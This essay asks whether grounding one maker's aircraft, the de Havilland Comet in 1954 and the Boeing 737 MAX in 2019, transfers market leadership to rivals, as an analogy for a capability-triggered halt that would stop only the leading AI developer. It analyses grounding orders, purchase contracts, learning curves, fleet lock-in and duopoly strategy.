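# Does halting one maker's product hand the market to its rivals? Aircraft groundings and the leading AI developer

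## What a grounding stops, and how to tell whether rivals took the lead

A grounding is an order or decision that stops every aircraft of one type from flying. Regulators and airlines ground aircraft when they suspect a design fault, and a grounding can last days or years. Since each airliner type comes from a single manufacturer, a grounding stops the use of one company's product while its rivals' aircraft keep flying and selling. This makes it a single-maker halt rather than an industry-wide halt, which would stop every company's product of the same kind. The two most discussed cases are the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, grounded in 1954, and the Boeing 737 MAX, grounded in 2019. The groundings are usually said to have given the early jet market to the Boeing 707 in the first case and the lead to Airbus in the second.

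The same question applies to artificial intelligence because a halt could also affect just one company, the developer whose model first crosses a capability trigger (a measured level of AI ability that requires a halt or a set of safeguards). That developer would probably be the leader, and its competitors, still below the trigger, could keep training.

### Who can ground an aircraft

International rules divide responsibility for an aircraft's safety between two kinds of state. The state of design is the country whose authority certified the aircraft type. For Boeing, that is the United States, acting through the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The state of registry is the country where a particular aircraft is registered. According to *Working Paper A41-WP/184* (2022) from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, states of registry rely on technical information that the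 manufacturer develops under the state of design's supervision. One would therefore expect the certifying authority to act first.

In March 2019 the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after at least ten other authorities had done so. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March, less than five months after a Lion Air MAX had crashed off Indonesia, and the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes the three days that followed. On 11 March the FAA told other countries' authorities that the aircraft could keep flying. By the 12th, authorities in ten countries, including China and Britain, had grounded it, and airlines in Brazil, India, Norway and elsewhere had stopped flying theirs. That evening Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head, said the data gave no basis for a grounding. The next morning Boeing showed FAA officials overlaid flight traces from the two crashes and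 told them that the position of a part found in the wreckage was consistent with a common cause. The FAA grounded the fleet at three that afternoon. The United States, as the certifying state, had most of the expertise on the MAX, but its airlines operated only 74 of the 387 then in service.

A regulator's power covers its own airlines and its own airspace. The FAA's grounding order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), bound US airlines and anyone flying a MAX in US territory. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) needed two documents for the same purpose. One, revised two weeks later as *Airworthiness Directive 2019-0051R1* (2019), suspended all flights of the two MAX models except ferry flights without passengers. The other, *Safety Directive 2019-01* (2019), barred foreign airlines from commercial MAX flights into, within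 or out of the EU. A worldwide grounding is a set of separate orders that regulators also lift separately, so its length depends on which order one counts. The FAA lifted its order in November 2020, but Boeing's annual report for that year still listed the grounding as in effect in some other jurisdictions.

Manufacturers can also prompt a stoppage. In April 2021, Boeing recommended that airlines take certain MAXs out of service because of a manufacturing problem that could affect a backup power control unit (FAA, 2021). The recommendation covered only some MAXs, so it was not a grounding in the sense used here.

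### What stops and what carries on

The FAA's order banned operating the aircraft but did not forbid Boeing to design or build them. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing. An airline that ignored the ban risked its operating certificate. The FAA could permit flights without passengers, for instance to take aircraft to storage or to test new ones from the factory. It could also issue experimental certificates so that Boeing could fly the design changes it wanted certified.

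A grounding usually stops deliveries too, because an airline normally pays the balance of the price at handover and has little reason to pay for an aircraft it cannot use. Boeing delivered no MAXs in the last three quarters of 2019 and resumed deliveries only in December 2020. Its deliveries of all 737 versions fell from 580 in 2018 to 127 in 2019 and 43 in 2020, though the pandemic caused part of the 2020 drop. Production can continue for as long as the manufacturer has the money and space to store the aircraft it cannot deliver.

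A grounding slows design work but doesn't stop it. Boeing spent $2.19 billion on research and development for commercial aircraft in 2018, $1.96 billion in 2019 and $1.39 billion in 2020, though the 2020 figure again reflects the pandemic as well as the grounding.

Airlines also need time to return a fleet to service after a grounding order ends. Under the FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order*, airlines with MAXs already on the US register first had to make the fixes required by an accompanying directive, train their pilots and finish maintenance work.

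### How airlines buy aircraft

New airliners can take years to arrive, so airlines order far ahead and try to keep some flexibility. *An empirical model of fleet modernization* (Oliveira, Caliari and Narcizo, 2020) describes how airlines usually combine binding firm orders with options, which they negotiate separately with the manufacturer if they later want to convert them into orders. Their contracts also give them the right to postpone deliveries.

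A contract from 1999, FindLaw's *Airbus A320 Purchase Agreement AVSA SARL and New Air Corp*, shows the machinery. It covers 25 firm aircraft for delivery between 2000 and 2003 and 25 options running on to 2007. Each aircraft has a delivery slot, a dated place in the manufacturer's production queue. The buyer put down a deposit on every aircraft, options included, and then owed advance payments as a share of a reference price:

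reference price = base price × (1 + 0.04N)

Here N is the number of years from 1999 to delivery, so the reference price for a 2003 delivery was 16 per cent above the base. If the buyer paid late, the seller could delay delivery by a month for every 30 days of arrears. Once the arrears passed 60 days, the seller could drop the original delivery date and offer a new one that fitted its other commitments. The parties kept part of the refund clause confidential, but its opening words deny the buyer any refund.

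Buyers can cancel their orders when the manufacturer is too late in delivering. A clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Unanticipated Delay* let Northwest Airlines terminate its agreement once an "excusable" delay had exceeded a stated number of months. Bloomberg describes a right to cancel when delivery is more than a year late as standard in the industry. Boeing's own risk disclosures, reproduced in Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*, also mention compensation and the right to substitute another Boeing model. AirInsight (2020), an aviation analysis site, concluded that because Boeing could not deliver the MAX on time, airlines could cancel without penalty and recover their deposits. A grounding that outlasts the contractual limit, unlike one of three months, therefore turns firm orders into something close to free options.

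An airline that cancels an order with one maker still needs a delivery slot from another. According to AirInsight, the A320 backlog stretched seven to eight years ahead before the pandemic, and airlines that might have wanted the aircraft could not get it when they needed it. A full order book therefore limits how much a rival gains from a grounding, at least at first.

### Four measures of leadership

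An aircraft maker can lead in net orders, deliveries, backlog or technology. Net orders are new orders minus cancellations over a period, and they reflect current demand from airlines. Deliveries are the aircraft that customers receive, and they bring in much of the cash. Backlog is the aircraft ordered but not yet delivered, so it grows when a maker sells well, but also when it builds slowly. A technical lead is an advantage in design, measured in lead time, which is how long a follower needs to reach the point where the leader is now.

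Manufacturers publish their commercial figures together. For the second quarter of 2026, Boeing (2026) reported 246 net orders, 171 deliveries and a backlog of over 6,200 aircraft, about nine years of work at that quarter's delivery rate. No company publishes its technical lead, so outsiders have to infer it from when comparable designs appear.

The measures can give very different results. In an invented example, Alder and Birch are the only two makers of one class of airliner, and regulators ground Alder's aircraft for most of a year.

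| | Alder (grounded) | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog at start of year | 4,000 | 4,100 |
| New orders | 400 | 450 |
| Cancellations | 250 | 50 |
| Net orders | 150 | 400 |
| Deliveries | 100 | 600 |
| Backlog at end of year | 4,050 | 3,900 |
| Time until next design is ready | 36 months | 54 months |

Birch had more net orders and deliveries for the year. Alder is still 18 months ahead on the next design, and its backlog started the year smaller than Birch's and ended it larger. But Alder's backlog grew only because it could not deliver. If it had delivered its usual 500 aircraft on the same orders, its backlog would have fallen to 3,650. An investor would therefore learn almost nothing from the fact that Alder overtook Birch in backlog.

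Under US accounting rules, a manufacturer must remove an order from its backlog when it can no longer assume that the customer is committed, even if the customer hasn't cancelled. In 2020 Boeing's commercial backlog fell by $34.6 billion because of cancellations, mainly of MAXs, and by another $54.45 billion because of these accounting adjustments, mainly for the MAX and the delayed 777X. Some of the customers whose orders were removed under the accounting rule may have eventually taken their aircraft. Counting every order that left the backlog as a lost sale will overstate the cost of the grounding.

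### Diversion, transfer and durability

A diversion is a sale that goes to a rival because the halted maker cannot supply it. Suppose that, of Alder's 250 cancelled aircraft, airlines dropped 110 because they were shrinking or bankrupt, swapped 50 for another Alder model, and replaced 90 with Birches. Only the 90 could be diversions, and some of those airlines may have already been planning to switch to Birch before the grounding. A few other airlines will have gone straight to Birch instead of placing new orders with Alder, and no ledger records these lost orders.

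A transfer of leadership is a bigger claim than a diversion. It means that a rival became first in the market only because of the halt. Hundreds of diversions can happen without a transfer. In the example, Birch delivered six times as many aircraft as Alder, but in a normal year it would still have led by 600 deliveries to 500, so the grounding only widened its lead.

A transfer is durable if it is still present at least five years after the halt ended. For the MAX, that was November 2025, five years after the FAA lifted its grounding. The five-year threshold is a convention, and it may be too short for deliveries. With a nine-year queue, some aircraft delivered at the five-year mark will have been ordered before the halt.

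Each of these claims depends on what would have happened without the halt, which nobody can observe. A sale was diverted only if the airline would otherwise have bought the halted maker's aircraft and completed the purchase. A transfer claim fails if the rival already had the better product and was about to take the lead. Even a rival that is still ahead five years later may owe its position to something that happened after the halt. AirInsight's explanation of the MAX cancellations shows how hard it is to separate the causes. Besides the contractual exit, it lists passengers' possible fear of the aircraft, which the crashes began and the grounding may have deepened, and Airbus slots that came free because the pandemic had cut demand.

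It also matters whether a claim is about deliveries or orders. In its report for 2020, Boeing said that the grounding and the stop in deliveries had significantly reduced its share of single-aisle deliveries in 2019 and 2020, but it said only that competitors might win more orders as a result.

### How much lead a halt uses up

For the technical lead there is a simple piece of arithmetic:

lead after the halt = L − H(1 − s)

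L is the leader's lead time before the halt and H is the length of the halt, both in months. During the halt, the leader still makes a share s of its normal progress, where s is 0 if all work stops and 1 if the halt does not affect development. The follower makes H months of progress in that time and the leader makes sH, so the lead shrinks by H − sH months.

If a leader is 36 months ahead and a halt lasts 24 months with s = 0.5, the leader makes 12 months of progress while the follower makes 24. The lead shrinks to 36 − 24 × 0.5 = 24 months. It would shrink to 12 months if the halt stopped all of the leader's work. At s = 0.5, the halt would have to last 72 months to erase the lead. A negative result would mean that the follower had passed the leader.

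The hardest number to estimate is s. Boeing spent 89 per cent as much on commercial research and development in 2019 as in 2018, but the share that counts towards a new design was probably lower, because money spent repairing an existing aircraft does little for the next one.

The formula also assumes that the follower moves at its normal pace. If diverted sales let it hire engineers and move at 1.25 times that pace, the 1 in the bracket becomes 1.25, and the same halt leaves the leader 18 months ahead instead of 24. If the accidents make regulators stricter with every manufacturer and the follower slows to 0.8 times its normal pace, the leader ends up almost 29 months ahead.

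## The view that a single-maker halt gives the market away

Engineering and popular histories commonly say that Britain lost the early jet market because of the Comet's crashes. UNC Charlotte's engineering case study, *Comet Jet Aircraft Crashes*, says the crashes ended Britain's "early leadership in commercial passenger jet aircraft". The British were far ahead of the United States in passenger jets when the Comet appeared, according to Smithsonian Magazine, but New Atlas calls their success in getting there first "a hollow victory". Key.Aero's *de Havilland DH106 Comet* says the Boeing 707 and the Douglas DC-8 won most of the early jet orders because of the Comet's problems, while de Havilland built only 114 Comets.

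Analysts said much the same of Boeing after 2019. Eleven months into the MAX grounding, the consultant Mark Martin spoke in Bloomberg Businessweek's *With the 737 Max Grounded, Airbus Can’t Build Planes Fast Enough* of a "huge hole" that Airbus could fill. He estimated that Airbus might one day deliver 60 to 65 per cent of single-aisle aircraft, up from about half. In the same article, Richard Aboulafia of the Teal Group called the moment one of "those enormously important inflection points". By 2021 some analysts thought it "almost impossible" for Boeing to catch up (World of Aviation, citing the Wall Street Journal). In April 2021 Boeing's chief executive, David Calhoun, conceded that the company could not make up the production it had lost and would simply "hold our ground", though it still aimed to split the market evenly with Airbus (FlightGlobal).

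The strongest case for this view rests on several premises. Airlines that need aircraft buy them from whoever can deliver. Once an airline has trained crews and stocked parts for one family of aircraft, it stays with that family for decades, so one order diverted to a rival leads to others later. The extra output lowers the rival's costs, so it can win more orders on price. The rival also learns from the published accident investigation, and the halted maker's reputation suffers. If they are all right, a halt only has to start the process, and the rival's lead can keep growing after regulators lift the grounding.

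### Buyers who cannot wait

Airlines do value early delivery. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 30 July 1997 declaring a concentration compatible* (1997) noted that a manufacturer with delivery slots to offer has a clear advantage when demand is rising fast. The decision concerned Boeing's takeover of McDonnell Douglas, then the third maker of large jets. American Airlines had just promised to buy only Boeing jets until 2018. In exchange, it reportedly received rights to buy more aircraft, with as little as 15 months' notice for single-aisle jets instead of the usual 18 to 36.

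Whether a halt diverts a particular buyer depends on the two makers' queues. Suppose an airline is d months from its delivery slot with the halted maker, and the halt pushes that whole queue back by H months. A rival whose first free slot is Q months away can deliver sooner only if

Q < d + H

In February 2020 Airbus had no free A320 slots until 2024, so Q was at least 47 months. An airline expecting its MAX in a year would have expected to save time by switching only if it thought the grounding would add almost three years to that wait. Ryanair, one of Boeing's biggest customers, was willing to discuss an order with Airbus, but Bloomberg Businessweek called the wait for Airbus planes a "nonstarter".

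The condition is easier to meet for airlines at the back of the halted maker's queue. It is easier still for those that have not ordered yet, since they face a long wait with either company. Even then, deliveries change slowly. After Boeing's results for 2023, the equity analyst Nicolas Owens told Morningstar that airlines that would never have bought from Airbus were probably considering it, but that newly ordered planes would not arrive until after 2030. Some of the interest may also have been a bargaining tactic. Dawn's *Why Airbus isn’t pouncing on Boeing’s 737 MAX turmoil* described Boeing customers courting Airbus in public, which observers thought was partly to get better terms from Boeing.

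Airlines can also use used aircraft to cover a gap. The European Commission found that these could meet some short-term needs of large airlines and were a feasible alternative for smaller ones.

The rival also needs buyers in a hurry and aircraft to sell at the same time, and these conditions tend to conflict. Airlines are least able to wait when travel is booming, but then the rival's slots are full as well. In the 2024 recovery, Aboulafia told Fortune (2024) that "people need more jets than they're getting". When the pandemic freed some Airbus slots in 2020, most airlines had too few passengers to be in a hurry. A rival can take many urgent orders only if it has idle factories, or if the market is so young that no maker has a long queue.

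### Fleets that stay with one family

The European Commission found good evidence that airlines tend to stay with the aircraft they already fly. Savings on spare parts and crew qualifications could lead an airline to choose a familiar type even when a competing aircraft was cheaper, and every airline that answered the Commission's question about this stressed the importance of its existing fleet. Of 561 airlines flying Boeing, McDonnell Douglas or Airbus jets at the end of 1996, 413 flew only one company's: 316 Boeing, 75 McDonnell Douglas and 22 Airbus. This is partly because many airlines were small, as more than half of the 561 had five aircraft or fewer. But aircraft also last a long time, and Boeing estimated a working life of 28 to 31 years for those designed after 1980.

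Zou, Yu and Dresner (2012), in *Fleet Standardization and Airline Performance*, measured how much a uniform fleet saves, using data on 28 US airlines from 1999 to 2009. They scored each fleet by adding up the squared shares of each aircraft type, so that a fleet of one type scores 1 and an even split between two scores 0.5. They did this separately for models (such as the 737-700), families (all 737s) and manufacturers. More uniform fleets had lower costs per seat-mile. In a simulation for 2007, American Airlines' costs would have been 10.9 per cent lower if its fleet had been as uniform as that of Southwest, which flew only 737s.

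Once Zou and colleagues had accounted for aircraft models and families, having a single manufacturer made no significant difference. So the lock-in is to the 737 rather than to Boeing. In their simulation of Southwest, adding 88 Boeing 717s, which belong to a different family from the 737, would have raised the airline's costs from 9.89 to 10.25 cents per seat-mile and cut its profit margin from 9.7 to 7.8 per cent. If Boeing ever replaces the 737 with an entirely new design, its customers will lose much of their reason to prefer Boeing.

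Fleet lock-in also protects the halted maker, which weakens the displacement argument. An airline with 200 grounded aircraft has already trained its crews and bought its parts, and adding a rival's aircraft family would bring extra costs. During a halt, a rival can win decades of business mostly from new airlines or those about to replace a whole fleet. Lock-in therefore favours a rival most when a product is new and few customers have committed to a maker.

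A large installed fleet does not guarantee that a maker will keep its lead, either. In 1997 the Commission calculated that Boeing and McDonnell Douglas together had built 84 per cent of the jets in service, against 14 per cent for Airbus. Airbus overtook Boeing in 2004, after the September 2001 attacks hit the US airlines that were Boeing's largest market, according to AIN's *Airbus Dominates Single-aisle Airliner Sales, Boeing Wins with Widebodies* (2026). If a rival could catch up from so far behind in seven years, a halted maker with a large fleet in service can presumably recover too.

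### How output lowers costs

Aircraft get cheaper to build as a manufacturer builds more of them. T. P. Wright described the pattern in 1936, and economists now write it as

C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b)

C(1) is the cost of the first aircraft, C(n) is the cost of the nth, and b measures how steeply the cost falls. If every doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost by 20 per cent, then 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b is about 0.32.

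Suppose Alder and Birch, the two invented makers from the earlier example, have each built 100 aircraft of a new type, and the hundredth cost $50 million. Regulators then ground Alder's aircraft, and Alder stops production while Birch builds another 100. Birch's 200th aircraft costs 50 × 2^(−0.32), or about $40 million. Alder's next one still costs about $50 million, 25 per cent more than Birch's. If Birch doubles its total output again before Alder restarts, its cost falls to about $32 million, and Alder's cost is then 56 per cent higher.

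This effect is much weaker for a mature product, because each doubling of the total built takes longer than the last. If Birch had already built 6,000 aircraft and added 600 during the halt, its costs would fall by only 3 per cent, so the halt would do far less harm than one of the same length in the first years of a new type.

The gap is smaller than the formula suggests for two other reasons. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) recounts that Wright's estimate of b for raw materials was only 0.0732, so a doubling saves about 5 per cent. It also cites a warning by the economist William Nordhaus that estimates of b tend to be too high when they ignore innovation from outside. Better tools and materials may be available to every manufacturer, including one whose aircraft are grounded.

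### Organisational forgetting

Manufacturers can also lose experience. In *Learning and Forgetting*, the economist Lanier Benkard (2000) studied the labour needed to build the L-1011, a wide-body airliner of which Lockheed built 250 between 1970 and 1984. Output varied between 4 and 42 aircraft a year. The 112th aircraft, in the fifth year of production, took about a sixth as many hours as the first. The hours then rose, although under Wright's curve they should have kept falling. Each doubling of output cut labour by 30 per cent over the first 112 aircraft. Over the whole run, each doubling cut it by only 18 per cent, and the curve fitted badly.

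Benkard explained the rise by what economists call organisational forgetting. Experience in aircraft production is mostly in the workforce, and a company that lays people off often cannot get the same ones back. The industry's union contract made the losses worse. Senior workers had a claim on better jobs as these came up, so filling one vacancy could move as many as ten people into work that was new to them. In Benkard's model, a company's experience E in month t depends on the previous month's experience and on q, the number of aircraft it built that month:

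E(t) = 0.96 × E(t−1) + q(t−1)

In Benkard's model, a company that builds nothing for a year keeps 61 per cent of its experience. Labour per aircraft varies with E^(−0.63), where E is experience, so doubling experience cuts the hours by about 36 per cent. The model fitted both the fall in hours and the later rise. Benkard also tested other explanations, including a 1977 strike, input prices and the cost of changing the production rate, but none accounted for the rise.

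Under these estimates, the damage from a halt is worse at first but wears off. If a maker has built at a steady rate for years and then builds nothing for 20 months, the length of the FAA's grounding of the MAX, its experience falls to 0.96^20, or 44 per cent of the old level, and each aircraft needs about 67 per cent more labour. Once production returns to the old rate, the shortfall in experience shrinks by 4 per cent a month. After five years, the threshold for a durable transfer, each aircraft needs only about 3 per cent more labour than before the halt. The rival's advantage fades in the same way, because the extra aircraft it built during the halt count for less every month.

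These numbers come from one aircraft that sold poorly, so they are only a rough guide to other aircraft. A maker can probably keep more of its experience by paying its workers through the halt, as Benkard suggests. Boeing also stopped building the MAX for only part of the grounding.

The rival's cost advantage will therefore last only if something keeps its output above the old level. Pricing might do this. A sale speeds up the seller's learning and may deprive a competitor of experience, so makers have a reason to sell early aircraft at a loss. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reports estimates that a new aircraft can sell for as much as 50 per cent below cost, and for even less when its competitors have more experience. *A Dynamic Analysis of the Market for Wide-Bodied Commercial Aircraft* (Benkard, 2004) found that the L-1011's price was below its average variable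 cost for essentially the whole 14-year run. Lockheed lost about $2.5 billion that way, on top of a similar sum for development. In Benkard's model this was rational, because Lockheed always had a reasonable chance of later success. A maker returning from a long halt may face the same choice between selling at a loss and giving up the market, and it may have less money to spend.

*Learning-By-Doing, Organizational Forgetting and Industry Dynamics* (Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues, 2010) provides the best theoretical support for the displacement view. It shows that a model with both learning and forgetting can produce aggressive pricing and a dominant firm, while a model with learning alone cannot. The model with both can also have several equilibria, so the same costs and demand can produce different patterns of competition. A halt could conceivably tip an industry from an even split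 into dominance by the rival. But the model shows only that dominance is possible, and whether a particular halt would cause it depends on costs and demand in that market.

### The investigation and the damaged name

Accident investigators publish their findings, so a rival can learn from a crash without having had one. Boeing, for example, could read the Comet inquiry's findings on metal fatigue before the 707 entered service. But the halted maker learns the same thing, usually sooner and in more detail, so publication mostly stops it from keeping the lesson to itself. The rival would get ahead this way only if it could still change its design cheaply while the halted maker was rebuilding aircraft it had already sold.

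Factory experience is harder for outsiders to pick up. Only about 70 per cent of what Lockheed's workers had learned on the standard L-1011 carried over to a shorter version built on the same production line. Benkard treated that as an upper limit for what would carry over between different aircraft programmes, even within one company.

On reputation, AirInsight thought a passenger boycott was more likely for the MAX than for earlier types that had returned from groundings, such as the DC-10, because those came back before social media. By April 2021, however, 19 airlines were carrying passengers on the MAX again (FlightGlobal). By late 2025 the MAX 8, the version involved in both crashes, had a larger share of the single-aisle backlog than its closest competitor, the A320neo, according to AIN's figures. This suggests little lasting aversion to the aircraft. A bad reputation would transfer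 leadership to a rival only if airlines also avoided the maker's later products, long after it had fixed the fault.

### A halt that outlasts the lead

A maker can also lose its technical lead during a halt, if it loses more progress than the lead it started with. This could plausibly have happened to de Havilland, the maker of the Comet. Smithsonian Magazine recounts that an American magazine editor who flew on the Comet regretted that the United States would have nothing like it for several years. The crashes then grounded it for four years, according to Key.Aero. If de Havilland made little progress in that time, the halt could have used up its whole lead.

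The MAX had no such lead. Airbus launched the A320neo in December 2010, and Boeing followed with the MAX the next July, so the grounding could only widen an existing gap.

Aboulafia's warning about Boeing was partly about the next aircraft. In August 2019 he had called Airbus "a winner only at the margins", because production limits kept it from taking many more orders (Malay Mail (2019)). Six months later, the "inflection point" was Boeing's upcoming decision on whether and how quickly to move on from the 737. If repairing the MAX used up the money and engineers that Boeing needed for a successor, the grounding could cause it to lose the lead in the next generation of aircraft, even if very few airlines switched to Airbus in this one.

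## The view that a halt changes little that lasts

Airbus's managers played down how much the MAX grounding would help the company. On 30 April 2019, seven weeks after the grounding began, chief executive Guillaume Faury said it "does not change the mid-term to long-term picture", Dawn reported. When analysts asked whether MAX customers had talked to Airbus about switching, he replied that "the A320 is the A320 and the Max is the Max", according to AIN's *Airbus Worries Max Crisis Could Affect FAA-EASA Alignment* (2019). His sales chief, Christian Scherer, predicted that Boeing would soon recover, according to Oman Observer's *Airbus sells longer-range A321, expects quick end to Boeing crisis* (2019). In August 2019, Richard Aboulafia called Airbus "a winner only at the margins".

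Airbus had reason to sound modest, since it would not want to be seen profiting from 346 deaths. Its managers also expected a short grounding. But Faury was still saying much the same in February 2020, eleven months into the grounding. *Airbus CEO sees no short-term benefit from Boeing Max woes* (McHugh, 2020) reported that he saw no short-term benefit because the A320 was sold out years ahead.

### A rival with nothing to sell

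An airline that leaves one maker's queue has to join the back of the other's. Across the market, the number of aircraft the rival can build limits how many deliveries can shift to it. If the rival has already sold everything it can make for years, a diverted order lengthens its queue without adding to its deliveries.

In the Alder and Birch example, Birch ended the year of the halt with 3,900 aircraft on order and builds 600 a year, so its queue is six and a half years long. The 90 aircraft diverted from Alder account for less than two months of that queue, and unless Birch speeds up, it will deliver none of them within five years. Meanwhile, cancellations have freed delivery slots at Alder. Once the halt is over, airlines placing new orders may find that Alder can deliver sooner than Birch, which would bring back some of the lost business.

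Birch could respond by building faster, so the argument holds only to the extent that something prevents this. Airbus faced considerable obstacles. It planned to make 60 single-aisle aircraft a month by mid-2019 and 63 in 2021, and Faury told analysts that it would not go beyond this because it was still recovering from the previous year's supply and production problems. The increase from 60 to 63 would add 36 aircraft a year, while Boeing, even after cutting its output to 42 a month, was building about 500 MAXs a year that it could not deliver. According to HMG Aerospace, engine makers had been holding Airbus back, and its newest assembly line, in Hamburg, was far less productive than planned. DW's *What Dubai deals say about the Airbus-Boeing duopoly* (2019) recounts that Airbus had to lower its delivery target because of the Hamburg delays when it reported its third-quarter results.

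Faury also said that the two companies' supply chains overlapped little, so slack at Boeing's suppliers would not help Airbus. Engines were a partial exception, because CFM, a joint venture of General Electric and Safran, made them for every MAX and for some A320neos. The Conversation reported in early 2020 that CFM had negotiated with Airbus to supply engines for a larger share of A320neos to make up for lost MAX work. Since engines had been a bottleneck, the grounding may have eased Airbus's production a little.

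A rival with a full order book can still take new orders. Airbus passed 1,000 orders in 2019, some from airlines that had once been loyal to Boeing. United Airlines, for example, ordered 50 of the new extra-long-range A321s for delivery from 2024, though these were to replace old Boeing 757s, and United may well have wanted the extra range even if the MAX had been flying. A rival with few delivery slots left can also charge more for them. Capacity limits how many aircraft a halt can shift between makers, but money can shift more easily, and the rival can spend it on its next design.

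Airbus did not see a rush of orders in the first months of the grounding. In the first quarter of 2019, it received 62 orders and 120 cancellations. By the end of June, its net orders for the year had risen to 88 while Boeing's stood at minus 119, according to Katz (2019), who credited much of Airbus's improvement to the launch of the long-range A321.

### Customers who stay, and some who arrive

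Fleet lock-in also protects the halted maker. In autumn 2019 Boeing still had nearly 5,000 737s on order. Faury told Leeham News that he expected both families to stay on the market "for quite a long time" (*It's not easy to compare*).

Some buyers even moved towards the grounded aircraft. In June 2019 International Airlines Group, which owns British Airways and Iberia, signed a letter of intent for 200 MAXs. *Boeing's Stunning Moment of Redemption* (Boucher, 2019) reports that the group had until then mainly flown Airbus aircraft on short routes. Air Astana signed a letter of intent for 30 that November, and an unnamed airline placed a firm order for 20. A letter of intent commits an airline to very little, but a large Airbus customer has good reason to keep a second supplier in business, and a maker with a grounded product is presumably willing to bargain. Boeing's customers had a similar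 motive when they negotiated publicly with Airbus. Both kinds of talks make a halt look more disruptive than it is, because many never lead to a change of supplier.

### Why the stronger firm may want its rival to survive

Dawn explained that Airbus might not want to ruin Boeing, because a badly weakened competitor can be dangerous in a duopoly, a market with two sellers. Aircraft costs depend heavily on volume, so neither company can let itself fall far behind. One that did might start a price war or launch an all-new aircraft, and the other would have to respond. Airbus already had about 60 per cent of the single-aisle market, and the consultant Rob Morris thought Boeing could not accept less than 40 per cent. If he was right, Airbus could gain almost no more share before Boeing would have to do something drastic.

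Airbus had faced this danger before. In 2011 Boeing was considering an all-new aircraft to beat the A320neo, an existing design with better engines. Airbus would have had to answer with a costly new aircraft when it already had other heavy demands on its cash, including its troubled A400M military transport. It put pressure on Boeing by agreeing to sell 460 jets to American Airlines, until then Boeing's territory. Boeing feared losing more such deals before an all-new jet was ready, so it put new engines on the 737 instead and won back almost half of the American order. That aircraft became the MAX, and Airbus was privately pleased that Boeing had chosen a strategy so like its own. If the MAX had failed in 2019, Airbus would again have faced the expensive contest it had avoided. Suppliers and banks also had money tied up in the existing aircraft and their resale value.

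This gives Airbus a motive for restraint but doesn't stop it from selling aircraft. Scherer was moving away from chasing market share at any cost, yet Airbus kept taking every order it could profitably fill. Restraint also makes most sense when there are only two sellers. With three or four, a company that holds back may leave the customers to another seller.

### The fast second

Economists of innovation offer a different reason to doubt that halts matter, which is that the pioneer in a new technology often loses even without one. It may lose to a "fast second", a company that lets someone else go first, watches what goes wrong and then quickly brings out a better product.

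In *On technological expectations*, first published in 1976, the economist Nathan Rosenberg argued that if buyers expect a technology to improve rapidly, it can be rational for them to turn down a version that is already better than what they have. He reprinted the essay in *Inside the Black Box* (1982), where he writes of "the possible wisdom of waiting" and quotes Karl Marx's remark that "the trail-blazers generally go bankrupt". A footnote gives metal fatigue in aeroplanes, the fault that brought down the Comet, as an example of a problem that emerges only after extensive use. Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, later found empirical support for Rosenberg's claim about buyers.

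A simple version of the buyer's choice shows how much better the second product must be. Suppose an airline plans T years ahead. The pioneer's aircraft would earn it v₁ a year more than its present fleet, and a better one, available in w years, would earn it v₂ a year more. Ignoring interest, and assuming it can buy only once, the airline should wait if

v₂ × (T − w) > v₁ × T

With T = 20, the second aircraft has to be worth at least 11 per cent more a year if the wait is two years, and 43 per cent more if it is six.

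Kline and Rosenberg use the Comet in *An Overview of Innovation* to illustrate the importance of timing. They write that Britain introduced a jet airliner "two years or so" before the United States and that the American jets quickly won because much better performance became available soon afterwards. They do not mention the grounding. But *Breakthrough innovations in aircraft and the intellectual property system, 1900-1975* (Mowery, 2015) dates the Comet to 1952 and the 707 to 1958, a gap of six years. An airline choosing in 1952 would therefore have needed a much larger improvement to justify waiting than Kline and Rosenberg's two years imply.

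The improvement was large. The first Comet carried 36 passengers, while the early DC-8 had 123 seats. The Comet also cost more to run than the DC-6, a piston-engined airliner of the time, although airlines could charge extra for its speed. De Havilland was also short of factory space for airliners. According to a 1950s Time article, the company could not build more Comets and still meet its military quotas, and American engine makers were catching up fast.

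Some of Mowery's own evidence suggests that the grounding did harm de Havilland. He calls the company's long absence from the market "disastrous" for its prospects in jets. He also shows that much of an airliner's improvement comes after it enters service. The DC-8's operating cost per seat-mile fell by more than half as Douglas fitted better engines, reshaped the wing and lengthened the body to hold 251 seats. A pioneer can learn from its aircraft in service before anyone else does, but it loses that advantage if they are grounded, while its competitors continue with designs informed by its mistakes. The fast-second argument may therefore be right about pioneers in general but understate the effect of a halt on one of them.

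It is also hard to say how often pioneers lose their lead. *First to Market, First to Fail*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, points out that some of the best-known evidence that they keep it came from surveys of surviving firms, which leave out the pioneers that failed. A list of famous bankrupt pioneers has the opposite bias, because it leaves out those that survived.

### Whether a prompt halt protects the maker

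An early halt might even help the halted company. Passengers and airlines can forgive a precaution more easily than a second crash, so a maker that stops at the first serious warning may keep more of its reputation than one that carries on. Regulators grounded the MAX only after its second crash. By early 2020, 40 per cent of travellers were willing to pay more or take a less convenient flight to avoid the aircraft, according to The Conversation.

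That figure can't show what the delay cost Boeing, because nobody knows how many travellers would have avoided the MAX after one crash and an immediate grounding. Surveys also record what people intend to do, which may differ from what they do when they see the fares. Better evidence would come from comparing makers that had similar faults but stopped at different times, using cancellations, aircraft prices and ticket sales for the affected type a few years after it returned. Makers stop more willingly when a fault is cheap to fix, though, which would make early halts look good even if timing had no effect. The most convincing comparisons would therefore involve delays unrelated to the fault, such as those caused by differences in regulators' rules about when to act.

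### The cruxes

Much of the disagreement is about what would have happened without the halt. Airbus was ahead before the MAX was grounded, and the Comet was small and costly to run before its crashes. A maker that is losing ground may also rush a design or take on too much technical risk. The crashes and the lost sales then have a common cause, and the halt gets blamed for the lost sales. To show that a halt transferred the lead, one would want evidence that the halted maker was keeping pace in orders beforehand and had a product that could have stayed competitive.

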